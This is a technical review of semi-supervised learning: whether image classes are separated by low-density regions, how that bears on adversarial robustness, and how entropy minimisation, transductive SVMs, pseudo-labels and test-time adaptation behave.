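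Unlabelled data can also help when clusters overlap, because the density jumps at the edge of the overlap. For continuous targets and a wide enough overlap, semi-supervised learning keeps a faster rate of error convergence than supervised learning however many labels there are, provided the amount of unlabelled data grows quickly enough. The overlap is denser than the regions next to it, so the benefit does not come from a sparse boundary.

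### Why the negative results do not contradict the positive ones

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) studied how much knowing p(x) helps a learner when nothing connects p(x) to the classes. They conjectured, as Mey and Loog recount, that it reduces the number of labels needed for the hardest labelling by at most a constant factor, which depends only on the set of classifiers the learner may choose from. They proved this for smooth densities on a line, for thresholds when labels are noise-free and for both thresholds and unions of intervals when labels are noisy.

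In the threshold case, n noise-free labels show that the class changes somewhere between the two nearest examples of opposite classes. This interval contains about 2/n of the inputs on average. A learner given p(x) can choose the point that divides those inputs in half, which may reduce the error by a constant factor but does not narrow the interval.

This is consistent with Rigollet's theorem because the two results cover different labellings. If the density has two humps, the worst threshold may run through the middle of one, and the cluster assumption rules that out.

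The conjectures do not hold in general. Mey and Loog report that modified versions hold, under some further conditions, for sets of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. When the VC dimension is infinite, some problems can be learned only with the help of unlabelled data. In one example, the inputs lie on an unknown closed loop in the plane, and each class occupies half of the loop. No number of labelled examples is enough for every possible loop, but a learner that knows the loop from unlabelled data only has to find the two points where the class changes. The data need not be sparse near those points, as on the evenly filled ring, so unlabelled data can provide unlimited help without low-density separation.

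Mey and Loog report that Lafferty and Wasserman (2007) studied predicting continuous targets from data on a manifold and showed that knowing the manifold does not by itself improve the worst-case rate for smooth functions, because a supervised learner can adapt to the manifold's dimension. For example, a method that averages over the nearest labelled examples already averages along the manifold, because all the examples lie on it.

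Lafferty and Wasserman also proved that unlabelled data do improve the rate under a smoothness assumption that ties the target to the density, a result that *Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework* (2026) cites. Unlike the manifold hypothesis, this assumption restricts how the target varies.

Recent theory makes a similar distinction. According to *Relatively Smart* (2026), unlabelled data do not improve worst-case error rates without assumptions about the distribution, but they can help dramatically for particular input distributions or when an assumption makes the inputs and classifiers compatible. *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance* (2026) repeats Rigollet's finding that unlabelled data do not help outside the clusters. It does not try to prove a faster rate for its own classifiers because, it says,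 this would require a "highly subtle construction" of the distributions.

### Low error without distance from the boundary

None of these arguments establishes claim C. The naming and causal arguments concern where classes come from and do not involve distance. The learning rates concern trained classifiers, but they measure how often a classifier errs on inputs from the source. Inputs just outside every cluster barely affect that error rate because the source rarely produces them.

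Rigollet's classifier takes a vote within each estimated cluster and outputs 0 everywhere else. He chose 0 only for convenience, since his error measure excludes inputs outside the clusters. Around a cluster of class 1, the classifier's boundary therefore follows the edge of the estimated cluster, with no margin. If the cluster is a thin layer around a low-dimensional manifold, every input in it is close to the boundary, yet the classifier can still satisfy Rigollet's bound.

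Singh and colleagues use a distance, γ, and a boundary down the middle of a gap of width γ would be γ/2 from the nearest data. However, a boundary along one side of the gap would have the same error rate, so their results give no reason for a learner to prefer the middle.

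## Whether real classes are separated by sparse regions

Claim A, that the true class changes where p(x) is small, is hard to test on photographs because nobody knows their density. Researchers have instead measured distances between examples, tested whether classes form disconnected sets, and trained models to estimate the density. Distances are the easiest to measure but the least direct evidence.

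### Distances between examples of different classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four image datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels, measuring distance in the L-infinity norm. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed digits from house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class subset of ImageNet).

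| Collection | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Half the training distance, in attack budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The last column exceeds 1 for all four collections, so an attacker could not reach a boundary placed midway between the classes.

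Yang and colleagues first removed a few images from two of the collections. One SVHN image appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three images in Restricted ImageNet were labelled both as a cat and as a dog. With these duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes would be zero. Removing obvious labelling errors is reasonable, but a minimum over tens of thousands of images can depend on a single pair.

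A control experiment by Yang and colleagues raises a bigger doubt. When they gave the images random labels, the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to its nearest neighbour with a different label was 0.476, compared with 0.479 for the real labels. A typical image is therefore hardly any farther from other classes than from images in general. The distances mostly reflect how thinly 50,000 images fill a space with 3,072 dimensions.

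Random labelling reduced the smallest distance between images of different classes from 0.212 to 0.125, and Yang and colleagues conclude that images of different classes are farther apart than images of the same class. But this drop may come from a few very similar pairs that random labelling puts in different classes. The evidence is better for MNIST, where the average distance also fell, from 0.990 to 0.902.

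### Why separation implies that a robust classifier exists

Yang and colleagues also proved that distance separation makes perfect robustness possible. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart. Let d_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest d_i(x).

For an input x of class y, the distance d_y(x) to class y is zero and the distance to every other class is at least 2r. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation shorter than r changes each distance by less than r. The distance to class y stays below r and the others stay above r, so the classifier's answer does not change. The classifier also makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

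The proof holds even if the classes are not natural groups. The randomly labelled CIFAR-10 training images are at least 0.125 apart, so r is half that distance, 0.0625, which is twice the usual attack budget. A classifier that robustly reproduces the random labels must therefore also exist.

The theorem also concerns everything the source can produce, while the measurements cover only the images in the collections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that any close pairs from different classes must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets.

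Ordinary network designs can represent classifiers that stay accurate under attack. When Yang and colleagues included the test images in training, a network classified 99.99% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. Without the test images, their best result was 52.32%. One of their adversarially trained networks withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but on only 43.5% of test images.

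*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise suggests that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. A robust classifier can exist even when the available examples are not enough to find it.

### Distances within a class

The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible input of a class. With only training examples, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest training image. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured how well this works on several image collections, including STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes. The table gives L2 distances between training images.

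| Collection | Smallest distance between classes | Largest distance within a class | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, L2 | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.40 | 16.2 | 96.9% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.83 | 51.7 | 35.5% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 52.5 | 17.6% | 4.5% |
| STL-10 | 15.3 | 145.0 | 28.0% | 11.3% |

For about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images, the closest training image in the L-infinity norm belongs to a different class. Classes can be separated by several times the attack budget and still be badly mixed, because images of the same class are usually no closer to each other than to images of other classes.

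The distance of zero for CIFAR-100 means that identical images appear under different labels. But Park and colleagues give 0.067 as the dataset's smallest L-infinity distance. Identical images are at distance zero in every norm, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of images.

Park and colleagues propose a stricter condition called alignment, which requires the two most distant examples of any class to be closer together than the two closest examples of different classes. When this holds, nearest-neighbour classification is always correct. None of these collections meets the condition, and they conclude, contrary to Yang and colleagues, that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the input space.

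That conclusion is too strong, because alignment is sufficient for accurate classification but not necessary. MNIST fails the alignment condition by a wide margin, yet its nearest-neighbour accuracy in the L2 norm is 96.9%. Alignment also rules out the long, curved clusters that the cluster assumption allows. The low accuracies on CIFAR-10 show that raw pixel distance is a poor predictor of class, but they refute neither the existence theorem nor claim A.

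### Whether the classes are disconnected

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, tried to detect gaps without measuring distances. They hypothesized that images lie on several disconnected manifolds, possibly of different dimensions, and that class labels roughly identify these manifolds.

The test uses generative models that turn random noise into images through a continuous function. The noise comes from one connected region, and a continuous function maps a connected region to a connected set of images. If the real images form separate pieces, a single model that covers them all must also cover some of the space between them. Using a separate model for each class avoids this problem.

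Brown and colleagues compared a single model with a set of per-class models that had the same total computing budget. As a control for the extra parameters, they also trained a set of models on random splits of the data. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better results.

| Collection | One model | Split at random | Split by class |
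|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 23.7 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 154.7 | 133.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 146.5 | 209.9 |

The class split was clearly best for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For SVHN, the random split did at least as well, although the scores varied widely between runs. For CIFAR-100, the class split did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per class. Splitting CIFAR-100 into clusters instead of classes improved the score to 134.3. This is consistent with gaps in the data, but those gaps may not lie between classes.

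Even the favourable results could occur with classes that meet. If two classes lie along lines that cross in an X, for example, each line is easier to model alone than the whole X, so separate models would probably perform better than a single one. A single model can also make images in a gap very rare, because a continuous function can stretch a small amount of noise across the gap. The test therefore cannot easily distinguish an empty gap from a sparse one.

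Brown and colleagues also estimated the dimension of each class and found a wide range of values in every dataset except SVHN. Classes with different dimensions can't all lie on a single manifold, but they can still touch, as a line can meet a surface. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites these experiments as evidence that images from different classes have disconnected supports.

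Classes also occupy very little of the input space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares the same photographs shrunk to several resolutions and finds that the volume containing most of a class falls exponentially as the number of pixels grows.

A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues shows that adversarial examples are almost unavoidable in high dimensions if the density of each class stays below a fixed limit. But if a class fits into a volume of about e^(−an), where n is the number of dimensions and a is a positive constant, its density must reach about e^(an) somewhere, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Yet networks became easier to attack at higher resolutions. Classes with tiny volumes also don't necessarily have a gap between them, since two thin sheets can touch.

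### How density depends on coordinates

A change of units alters distances but not density ratios, because it stretches or shrinks the whole space evenly. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) considers uneven changes of coordinates. These raise density where they squeeze points together and lower it where they spread points out, so they can change density ratios too.

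For a one-dimensional input, let F(x) be the share of inputs below x. The slope of F is then the density p(x). Using z = F(x) as the new coordinate gives

z = F(x), so dz/dx = p(x)

density of z = p(x) / (dz/dx) = p(x) / p(x) = 1

For the two Gaussians with a = 3, the density at the best boundary is 2.2% of the density at a class mean, so low-density separation holds. In the new coordinate, the density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so the assumption fails even though the classification problem is the same. The best boundary is now at z = 0.5, and the lowest possible error is still 0.13%.

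Le Lan and Dinh explain that a similar map exists in any number of dimensions if the density is positive throughout a convex region. The map fails across an empty gap because F is flat there and cannot be inverted. A continuous, invertible change of coordinates can narrow an empty gap but never close it. Unlike distance or low density, the disconnectedness that Brown and colleagues tested therefore does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

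Pixel values are only one way to represent an image. Le Lan and Dinh point out that practitioners have also trained classifiers on JPEG data and on encrypted images. However, limits on the size of adversarial perturbations are usually defined in terms of pixels, so pixel density is the natural density to compare with adversarial examples.

### Why density models can favour foreign images

Density is hard to interpret even when the coordinates are fixed. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that deep density models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher densities to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Le Lan and Dinh cite several studies in which such models failed to distinguish SVHN images from their training data, and argue that even a perfect density model could fail this way.

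Suppose an image consisted of 3,072 independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density would be proportional to exp(−s/2), where s is the sum of the squared values. For almost every sample, s is close to 3,072, but at the centre of the distribution s is 0, so the density there is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at a typical sample. Samples still almost never fall near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. Similarly, plain, low-contrast images may have a high density under a model of CIFAR-10 but almost never appear among its samples.

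This also complicates the idea that a straight line between examples of different classes passes through a low-density region. At the midpoint between two samples from this Gaussian, s is about 1,536, so the density is e⁷⁶⁸ times higher than at either end. A blend of two photographs could also have a higher density than either photograph, even if no camera would produce it. The rarity of such blends in a collection does not show that p(x) is low there, and a density model's score is not reliable evidence of it either.

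### Tasks and images without a clear gap

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of a photograph. A network classifies each pixel using the area around it, so the input for each decision is effectively a patch centred on that pixel.

Suppose a patch of 31 by 31 pixels slides from a road onto a car, one pixel at a time. Its class changes when the edge of the car passes the centre of the patch. The edge enters the patch well before then and moves one pixel within it at each step, so successive patches are no farther apart when the edge crosses the centre. Patches with the edge just left of centre should also be about as common as patches with it just right of centre. French and colleagues examined patches of this kind in 2020 and found no drop in density at class edges.

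Low-density separation fails here because the task places its boundary in the middle of a continuous range of common inputs, as an age limit does. The labels are not ambiguous, since a person can usually see exactly where the car begins.

Whole photographs can also be ambiguous. The 2019 data set CIFAR-10H contains labels from about 50 people for each test image in CIFAR-10. People agree on most images but split on some. If the split reflects the true class probabilities, images with an almost even split lie close to the best possible boundary, so the density there is not zero. There are few such images, which is consistent with the density being low.

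The nearest-neighbour distances did not show this ambiguity. Every CIFAR-10 test image, including those whose labels people disagree on, is at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. An image can be ambiguous without being close in pixel values to any training image.

### Clusters inside trained networks

Classes often look far better separated inside a trained network than in the pixels. The last hidden layer turns each image into a list of features, from which the network calculates its class scores. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern they called neural collapse. If training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class contract towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread evenly apart.

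A network can produce these clusters even when the inputs of different classes are close together. Suppose that two classes of one-dimensional inputs are 0.001 apart, and a network multiplies distances by 1,000. Their features are then 1 apart, but moving an input by 0.001 is still enough to move its feature from one class to the other. Collapse describes the features of the training images and does not limit how steeply features change between them.

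Park and colleagues observed this effect in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour classification on its last-layer features was 92.65% accurate for clean test images, compared with 35.5% using L2 distance between pixels. Under attacks with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the accuracy on features fell to 0%. For 99.99% of the attacked images, the nearest training features belonged to the class that the network had wrongly predicted. The attacks had therefore moved the images' features into another class's part of feature space rather than into a gap between classes.

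Yang and colleagues found that, within the attack budget, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's outputs could change by an average of about 426 per unit of input distance. For a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the figure was about 13. Its robust accuracy was 48.58%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network.

Networks may also distinguish unlabelled groups within a class. For example, a network trained only with the label "flower" may still respond differently to roses and sunflowers. Carbonnelle trained more than 500 networks with different settings and devised five measures of how well each one distinguished such groups. On all five measures, networks that distinguished the groups better also tended to generalise better to new images.

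Carbonnelle then studied simple networks trained on artificial data with known clusters. During training, individual neurons responded increasingly strongly to the clusters in a class that already activated them most, and less to the other clusters in that class. Some neurons came to distinguish clusters within one class more sharply than clusters from different classes.

Complete neural collapse would erase differences within a class from the last layer, but those differences could survive in earlier layers or while the collapse is incomplete. Carbonnelle's results support the idea that classes contain several groups and that finding them helps a classifier. But these results describe network responses rather than the density of images, so they do not establish that sparse regions separate the groups in pixel space.

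## Entropy minimisation

In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) added a term to the training objective that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled inputs. The term is meant to place the learned boundary where inputs are rare, and it requires no model of the density p(x). The method assumes that the true classes also change where inputs are rare, which nobody has confirmed for photographs.

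### Deriving the objective

The derivation starts from the likelihood. Suppose each example comes with a set of classes that could be correct. The set contains one class for a labelled example and all classes for an unlabelled one. Training maximises the log of the total probability that the model gives to the set. For an unlabelled example this total is always 1, so its log is 0 whatever the network's weights are, and the example has no influence on training.

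This step assumes that labels are missing at random, meaning that the class does not affect whether the label is missing for a given input. Grandvalet and Bengio give opinion polls as a counterexample in a later chapter on the method, published in Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien's *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006). People may refuse to answer a poll because they hold an embarrassing view.

For unlabelled examples to matter, the learner needs a prior, a preference for some weights over others before it has any labels. Unlabelled data are most informative when the classes overlap little, so Grandvalet and Bengio chose a prior that favours little overlap. They measured overlap by the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the class once the input is known:

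H(y|x) = average over inputs x of −Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x), summed over the classes c

With two classes and natural logarithms, the entropy of an input's class probabilities is 0.693 if they are equal, 0.325 if one is 0.9, and 0.056 if one is 0.99.

Many priors would favour low entropy. Grandvalet and Bengio selected one by the maximum entropy principle, which picks the least specific distribution that has the required average. (This second entropy measures how spread out the prior is and has nothing to do with the classes.) The result is

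prior(θ) ∝ exp(−λ H(y|x))

where a larger λ expresses a stronger preference for low conditional entropy.

Calculating H(y|x) exactly would require p(x), because the average runs over all inputs that the source could produce. Grandvalet and Bengio replaced it with the average over the unlabelled examples they had. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and taking logs gives the objective to maximise:

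Σ log p_θ(y|x) over the labelled examples − λ × (mean entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled examples)

Their own formula uses the sum of the entropies instead of the mean, which only changes the scale of λ.

The derivation gives no reason to believe that real classes overlap little. Grandvalet and Bengio acknowledge that the assumption is optimistic for some problems, and they rely on λ to limit the damage. The penalty also measures the model's confidence in its own predictions, which can be high even when the classes overlap.

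### How the penalty moves the boundary

For two classes, let z be the difference between their scores and p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) the probability of the first class. The boundary is at z = 0. The derivative of the entropy H with respect to z follows from the chain rule:

dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p) = −z

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Reducing the entropy at an unlabelled point therefore raises its score z if z is positive and lowers it if z is negative. The size of the gradient depends on how confident the prediction already is.

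| Score z | Probability p | Entropy | Size of the push, z p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.663 | 0.118 |
| 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.466 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.191 | 0.136 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

For a binary classifier with logit z, the entropy gradient with respect to z is zero at the decision boundary, because entropy falls equally in either direction. The gradient is largest in magnitude near z = ±1.54 and shrinks towards zero as predictions become more confident.

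The inputs are fixed, so the scores can change only if the weights do. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and the score is z = w(x − t), with slope w and the boundary at t. Each point pushes the boundary away from itself, so the boundary moves away from the side with more points close to it, usually towards a sparser region.

If the slope is steep, only points very close to the boundary have appreciable entropy. The mean entropy is then approximately

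p(t) × π² / (3w)

where p(t) is the input density at the boundary and π²/3 is the area under the curve of entropy against z. The penalty is thus proportional to the density at the boundary, which is what low-density separation requires. For the two Gaussians with a = 3, moving a steep boundary from a class mean to the midpoint cuts the penalty by a factor of about 45.

But the formula also contains the slope w, and doubling w halves the penalty without moving the boundary. Grandvalet and Bengio point out that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, stops the entropy from becoming too small near the boundary and so favours a boundary in a low-density region. The link between entropy and density depends on some such limit on the weights.

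In more than one dimension, the mean entropy is roughly the density divided by the slope of the score, summed over the whole boundary. Part of the boundary can therefore lie in a dense region and add little to the mean entropy if the score is steep there.

Lawrence and Jordan describe a similar problem with a different method in the book edited by Chapelle and colleagues. They placed a "null category" between two classes and assumed that no input comes from it. The width of this category is fixed in units of the score, so if the scores can grow without limit, its effective width shrinks to nothing and the unlabelled data have no effect. They added a penalty on the scale of the scores to prevent this.

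### Experiments on clusters and faces

Grandvalet and Bengio first tested the method on two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions. They varied the distance between the class means so that the lowest possible error ranged from 1% to 20%. The training sets had 50, 100 or 200 labelled examples and between 1 and 100 times as many unlabelled ones. This gave 75 combinations, each with ten random samples.

They added the entropy penalty to logistic regression, a classifier whose score is linear in the input. For comparison, they fitted a mixture of two Gaussians with the expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM), which alternates between estimating the class of each unlabelled example and refitting the Gaussians. EM had the advantage of assuming the correct type of distribution and starting from the true parameters.

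| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, labelled examples only | 14.9% |
| Logistic regression with the entropy penalty | 14.1% |
| Gaussian mixture fitted by EM | 15.6% |
| Logistic regression with every example labelled | 10.4% |
| Lowest possible error | 7.7% |

On average, the penalty gave less than a fifth of the improvement that labelling every example would have given. It helped mostly on problems with a low minimum error. This fits the density argument, because at a minimum error of 20% the class means are only 0.84 standard deviations from the midpoint, so the two classes' densities merge into a single hump with no gap between them. At a minimum error of 5%, three unlabelled examples for each labelled one were enough for a considerable improvement. The Gaussian mixture has far more parameters to estimate and overtook the entropy method only when there were about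 100 unlabelled examples for each labelled one.

In the second test, 2% of each class came from a much wider Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. These outliers made the mixture model's assumptions slightly wrong, and its error rose above that of logistic regression at every sample size. Adding unlabelled data at first helped the mixture model and then harmed it, while the entropy method kept improving. With 50 labelled examples, increasing the unlabelled examples from 50 to 1,500 cut the entropy method's error from 8.5% to 6.6%.

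The third test violated the low-density assumption. The inputs again formed two Gaussian clusters, but the class now depended on whether an input's second coordinate was larger than its first, so the true boundary cut each cluster in half. The mixture model's error rose steadily as unlabelled data was added. For the entropy method, cross-validation, which tests each setting on labelled examples held back from training, chose values of λ close to zero, so the method did almost exactly as well as logistic regression trained on the labelled data alone.

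The third result shows that it helps to be able to switch the penalty off, but deciding when to do so requires labels. Grandvalet and Bengio had at least 50 labelled examples for a two-class problem. With one or two per class, cross-validation could hardly detect a harmful penalty, yet unlabelled data would be most valuable in that setting.

The gain on real images was small. The dataset contained 375 greyscale photographs of faces, each showing one of seven expressions, and a tenth of the photographs were labelled. Logistic regression with a nonlinear kernel had an error rate of 53.6% (± 1.3), and adding the entropy penalty reduced it to 52.0% (± 1.9), a difference within the stated uncertainty. People misclassify about 20% of the same images.

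Nearest-neighbour classification did worse, at 63.1%. Grandvalet and Bengio suggest this is because the collection includes several photographs of each person, so the closest image often shows the same person with a different expression. If so, the photographs may cluster by person, and a boundary that follows the gaps between these clusters would not separate expressions.

### Transductive support vector machines

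An older method pushes the boundary away from unlabelled points directly. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates the labelled examples with the largest possible margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest example. Vapnik proposed a transductive version, which also counts the unlabelled test inputs when it measures the margin. "Transductive" means that the learner has to classify only a known set of inputs, so it can use their positions during training. For labels of +1 and −1, the method chooses the weights w, an offset b and a label for every unlabelled input so as to

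minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example, labelled or not

These conditions keep every example at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the largest margin. In practice, a softer version allows some examples to be closer but adds a penalty for each one.

Joachims explains in the book edited by Chapelle and colleagues why the transductive method suits text. Words such as "pepper" and "salt" tend to occur together, so two documents on the same topic may share no informative words but still be linked by a third document that shares words with both. On Reuters news articles, the method had its largest advantage when there were few labels, and the advantage grew with the number of test articles. On one task with news postings, it almost halved the error with 16 training examples, but it was significantly worse than an ordinary support vector machine at predicting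 protein function.

Finding the best labels is difficult because u unlabelled inputs can be labelled in 2ᵘ ways. Joachims reports that exact methods could handle fewer than 100 test examples in reasonable time. His own program improved an initial labelling step by step, which let it handle up to 100,000 examples but did not guarantee the best labelling. Chapelle and Zien used gradient descent instead.

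Grandvalet and Bengio proved in their chapter of the same book that entropy minimisation can approach the same solution. They considered a linear classifier whose labelled examples are separable and let the permitted size of its weights grow without limit. The best solution then converges to the boundary with the largest margin over all examples, labelled and unlabelled. This happens because, at large scores, an example's contribution to the objective shrinks almost exponentially with its score, so the example closest to the boundary dominates the total.

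In this special case, low entropy leads to a version of claim C, that the boundary is far from the data. The proof relies on a linear score, whose slope is the same everywhere. In a deep network the slope varies with the input, so a high score does not guarantee a distant boundary.

### Pseudo-labels

In self-training, a neural network learns from pseudo-labels, the classes it assigns to unlabelled inputs. Grandvalet and Bengio treat this as the special case λ = 1 of their objective. They expected that a lower λ would let the user limit the influence of the unlabelled data, and that raising λ slowly from zero would help training avoid poor solutions. With λ = 0, logistic regression has a single best solution, but the entropy term creates many local optima, and their number tends to grow with λ and the number of unlabelled examples.

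The correspondence is looser when the pseudo-labels are hard, with all the probability on the predicted class. The training loss for a point with z > 0 is then −log p, and its gradient with respect to the score has magnitude 1 − p. This is 0.38 at z = 0.5 and 0.002 at z = 6, compared with 0.118 and 0.015 for the entropy penalty. Hard pseudo-labels therefore have the largest effect on the points whose class is least certain, while the entropy penalty hardly affects points very close to the boundary. Many versions of self-training avoid this problem by using only confident predictions.

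Lee proposed pseudo-labels for MNIST digits in 2013 and described them as equivalent to entropy regularisation, according to *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024). Lee's plots of the network's features suggested that pseudo-labels work partly by gathering inputs into clusters away from the decision boundary. Press and colleagues doubt that the two methods are equivalent in general, because later experiments found pseudo-labels less effective on larger image collections.

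### Abrupt changes between data points

Grandvalet and Bengio pointed out that approximating the average over all inputs with an average over examples fails if the classifier's output changes abruptly between data points in regions where the density is not low.

Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that 1,000 unlabelled examples lie 0.001 apart. If the classifier's score zigzags between +10 at one example and −10 at the next, its predictions on the examples are almost certain, with a mean entropy of only 0.0005. Over all inputs, the mean entropy is about 0.16, more than 300 times as high. The penalty computed from the examples is therefore nearly zero, even though the classifier has 999 boundaries, all in a region as dense as any other.

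Grandvalet and Bengio therefore added a smoothness penalty in their experiments. Ordinary logistic regression has a linear score, which cannot oscillate between examples. A deep network's output can change much more between examples, and a space with thousands of dimensions has far more room between them. A network could classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and with certainty, but still change its prediction within 8/255 of each image.

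Low entropy on the examples puts no useful limit on how close the decision boundary is to them, because real networks are steep enough to go from a confident prediction to the boundary over a short distance. At the rate of change that Yang and colleagues measured for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the outputs can change by about 13 within the attack budget, and a score difference of only 6 already corresponds to a probability of 0.998.

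More unlabelled photographs would not help if the boundary runs just off the data manifold, because even the exact conditional entropy could then be close to zero. The network would then satisfy claim B but fail claim C.

### Collapse and confident errors

The entropy penalty is lowest when every prediction is certain, and a network can achieve this by confidently putting every input in the same class. This collapse lowers the likelihood of labelled examples from the other classes, but that may not be enough to prevent it if labels are few or λ is large. Without any labels, nothing in the objective prevents it.

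*CAMA* (2026), which studies vision-language models that adapt to new images while in use, proves a simple bound. Suppose that a network ranks the same class first for every input in a batch. Then

average probability of that class ≥ exp(−mean entropy)

If training reduces the mean entropy to 0.1, the network gives this class an average probability of at least 0.90. At zero entropy, it gives the class a probability of 1 for every input in the batch. *CAMA* also shows that a gradient step on an input's scores widens the lead of the top class over every other class. An input can therefore change class only if other inputs' effect on the shared weights outweighs its own.

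Entropy minimisation can also make errors more confident. If a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.6 for dog, the entropy penalty pushes the prediction further towards dog, because the gradient depends on the prediction and not on the true class. If most nearby photographs are on the cat side of the boundary, they may shift the boundary far enough to correct the error, but if most are on the dog side, they make the error worse.

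Even if a network doesn't predict the same class for every input in a batch, a milder bias can also put it at risk of collapse. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) compared the true share of each class with the share that networks predicted before entropy minimisation, on medical images and ImageNet. The greater the difference, the more likely the network was to collapse afterwards.

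*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes a second shortcut, inflating the scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten lowers the entropy without moving the boundary. According to Press and colleagues, Oliver and colleagues observed this in 2018 on "two moons", an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Entropy minimisation failed there because the network inflated its scores. The moons have a clear gap between them, so claim A held, but the method still did not find the right boundary. Very large scores can also flatten the training loss around each input, so gradient-based attacks fail and the network appears more robust than it is.

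### Adapting a network at test time

Most recent research applies entropy minimisation to networks that have already been trained. *Tent* (2020) introduced this approach for unfamiliar data, such as photographs with noise or motion blur. The network receives a batch of unlabelled test images, and gradient descent reduces the mean entropy of its predictions. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains, the method changes only the scale and shift that normalisation layers apply to their features. Because the final layer stays fixed, the class boundary in its feature space does not move, and adaptation moves the images' features relative to that boundary.

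Fixing the final layer largely prevents the network from inflating its scores, and Press and colleagues note that the two-moons failure does not arise in most such cases. However, the objective includes no labelled examples, so the method depends entirely on what the network learned earlier.

Confident predictions are more often correct, so researchers originally thought that raising confidence might raise accuracy. Press and colleagues tested this by adapting a network to ImageNet photographs with added noise. Using all the photographs raised its accuracy on a separate set by 12.38 percentage points. Accuracy still rose by 10.50 points when they removed the 45% of photographs that the network had initially classified correctly, including many of those it was most confident about. When they removed every photograph whose true class was among the network's ten most likely classes, the gain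 was still 7.88 points.

Entropy minimisation does not require correct initial predictions. Press and colleagues propose that it works by gathering the features into tighter clusters. They adapted a ResNet-50 to each of many sets of corrupted ImageNet images, for 50,000 steps per set, and measured how distinct the clusters were and how far they lay from the average features of the corresponding training classes.

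Accuracy first rose and then fell. During both the rise and the fall, the clusters became more distinct in more than 98% of cases. Their distance from the training classes changed little during the rise but grew markedly during the fall, and larger increases tended to accompany larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). This correlation does not prove that the drift causes the errors. But the results show that a network can separate its inputs into increasingly distinct clusters while its classification gets worse, so clear gaps in feature space are poor evidence that the boundary between clusters is correct.

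Press and colleagues also used this behaviour to estimate a network's accuracy without labels. If the network's features are well clustered from the start, entropy minimisation changes few of its predictions. They counted the changes, gave more weight to those where the network had been confident, and estimated accuracy from the total. Over 23 data sets, the estimates were wrong by an average of 5.75 percentage points.

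Researchers have tried several ways to delay or prevent the decline. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can accumulate as a network adapts. It also describes EATA, a method whose developers found that adapting to high-entropy inputs can reduce accuracy. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) also leaves out such inputs, because they can produce large and noisy gradients. It then looks for weights that would keep the entropy low even if they changed slightly, and adds penalties designed to keep the features from collapsing.

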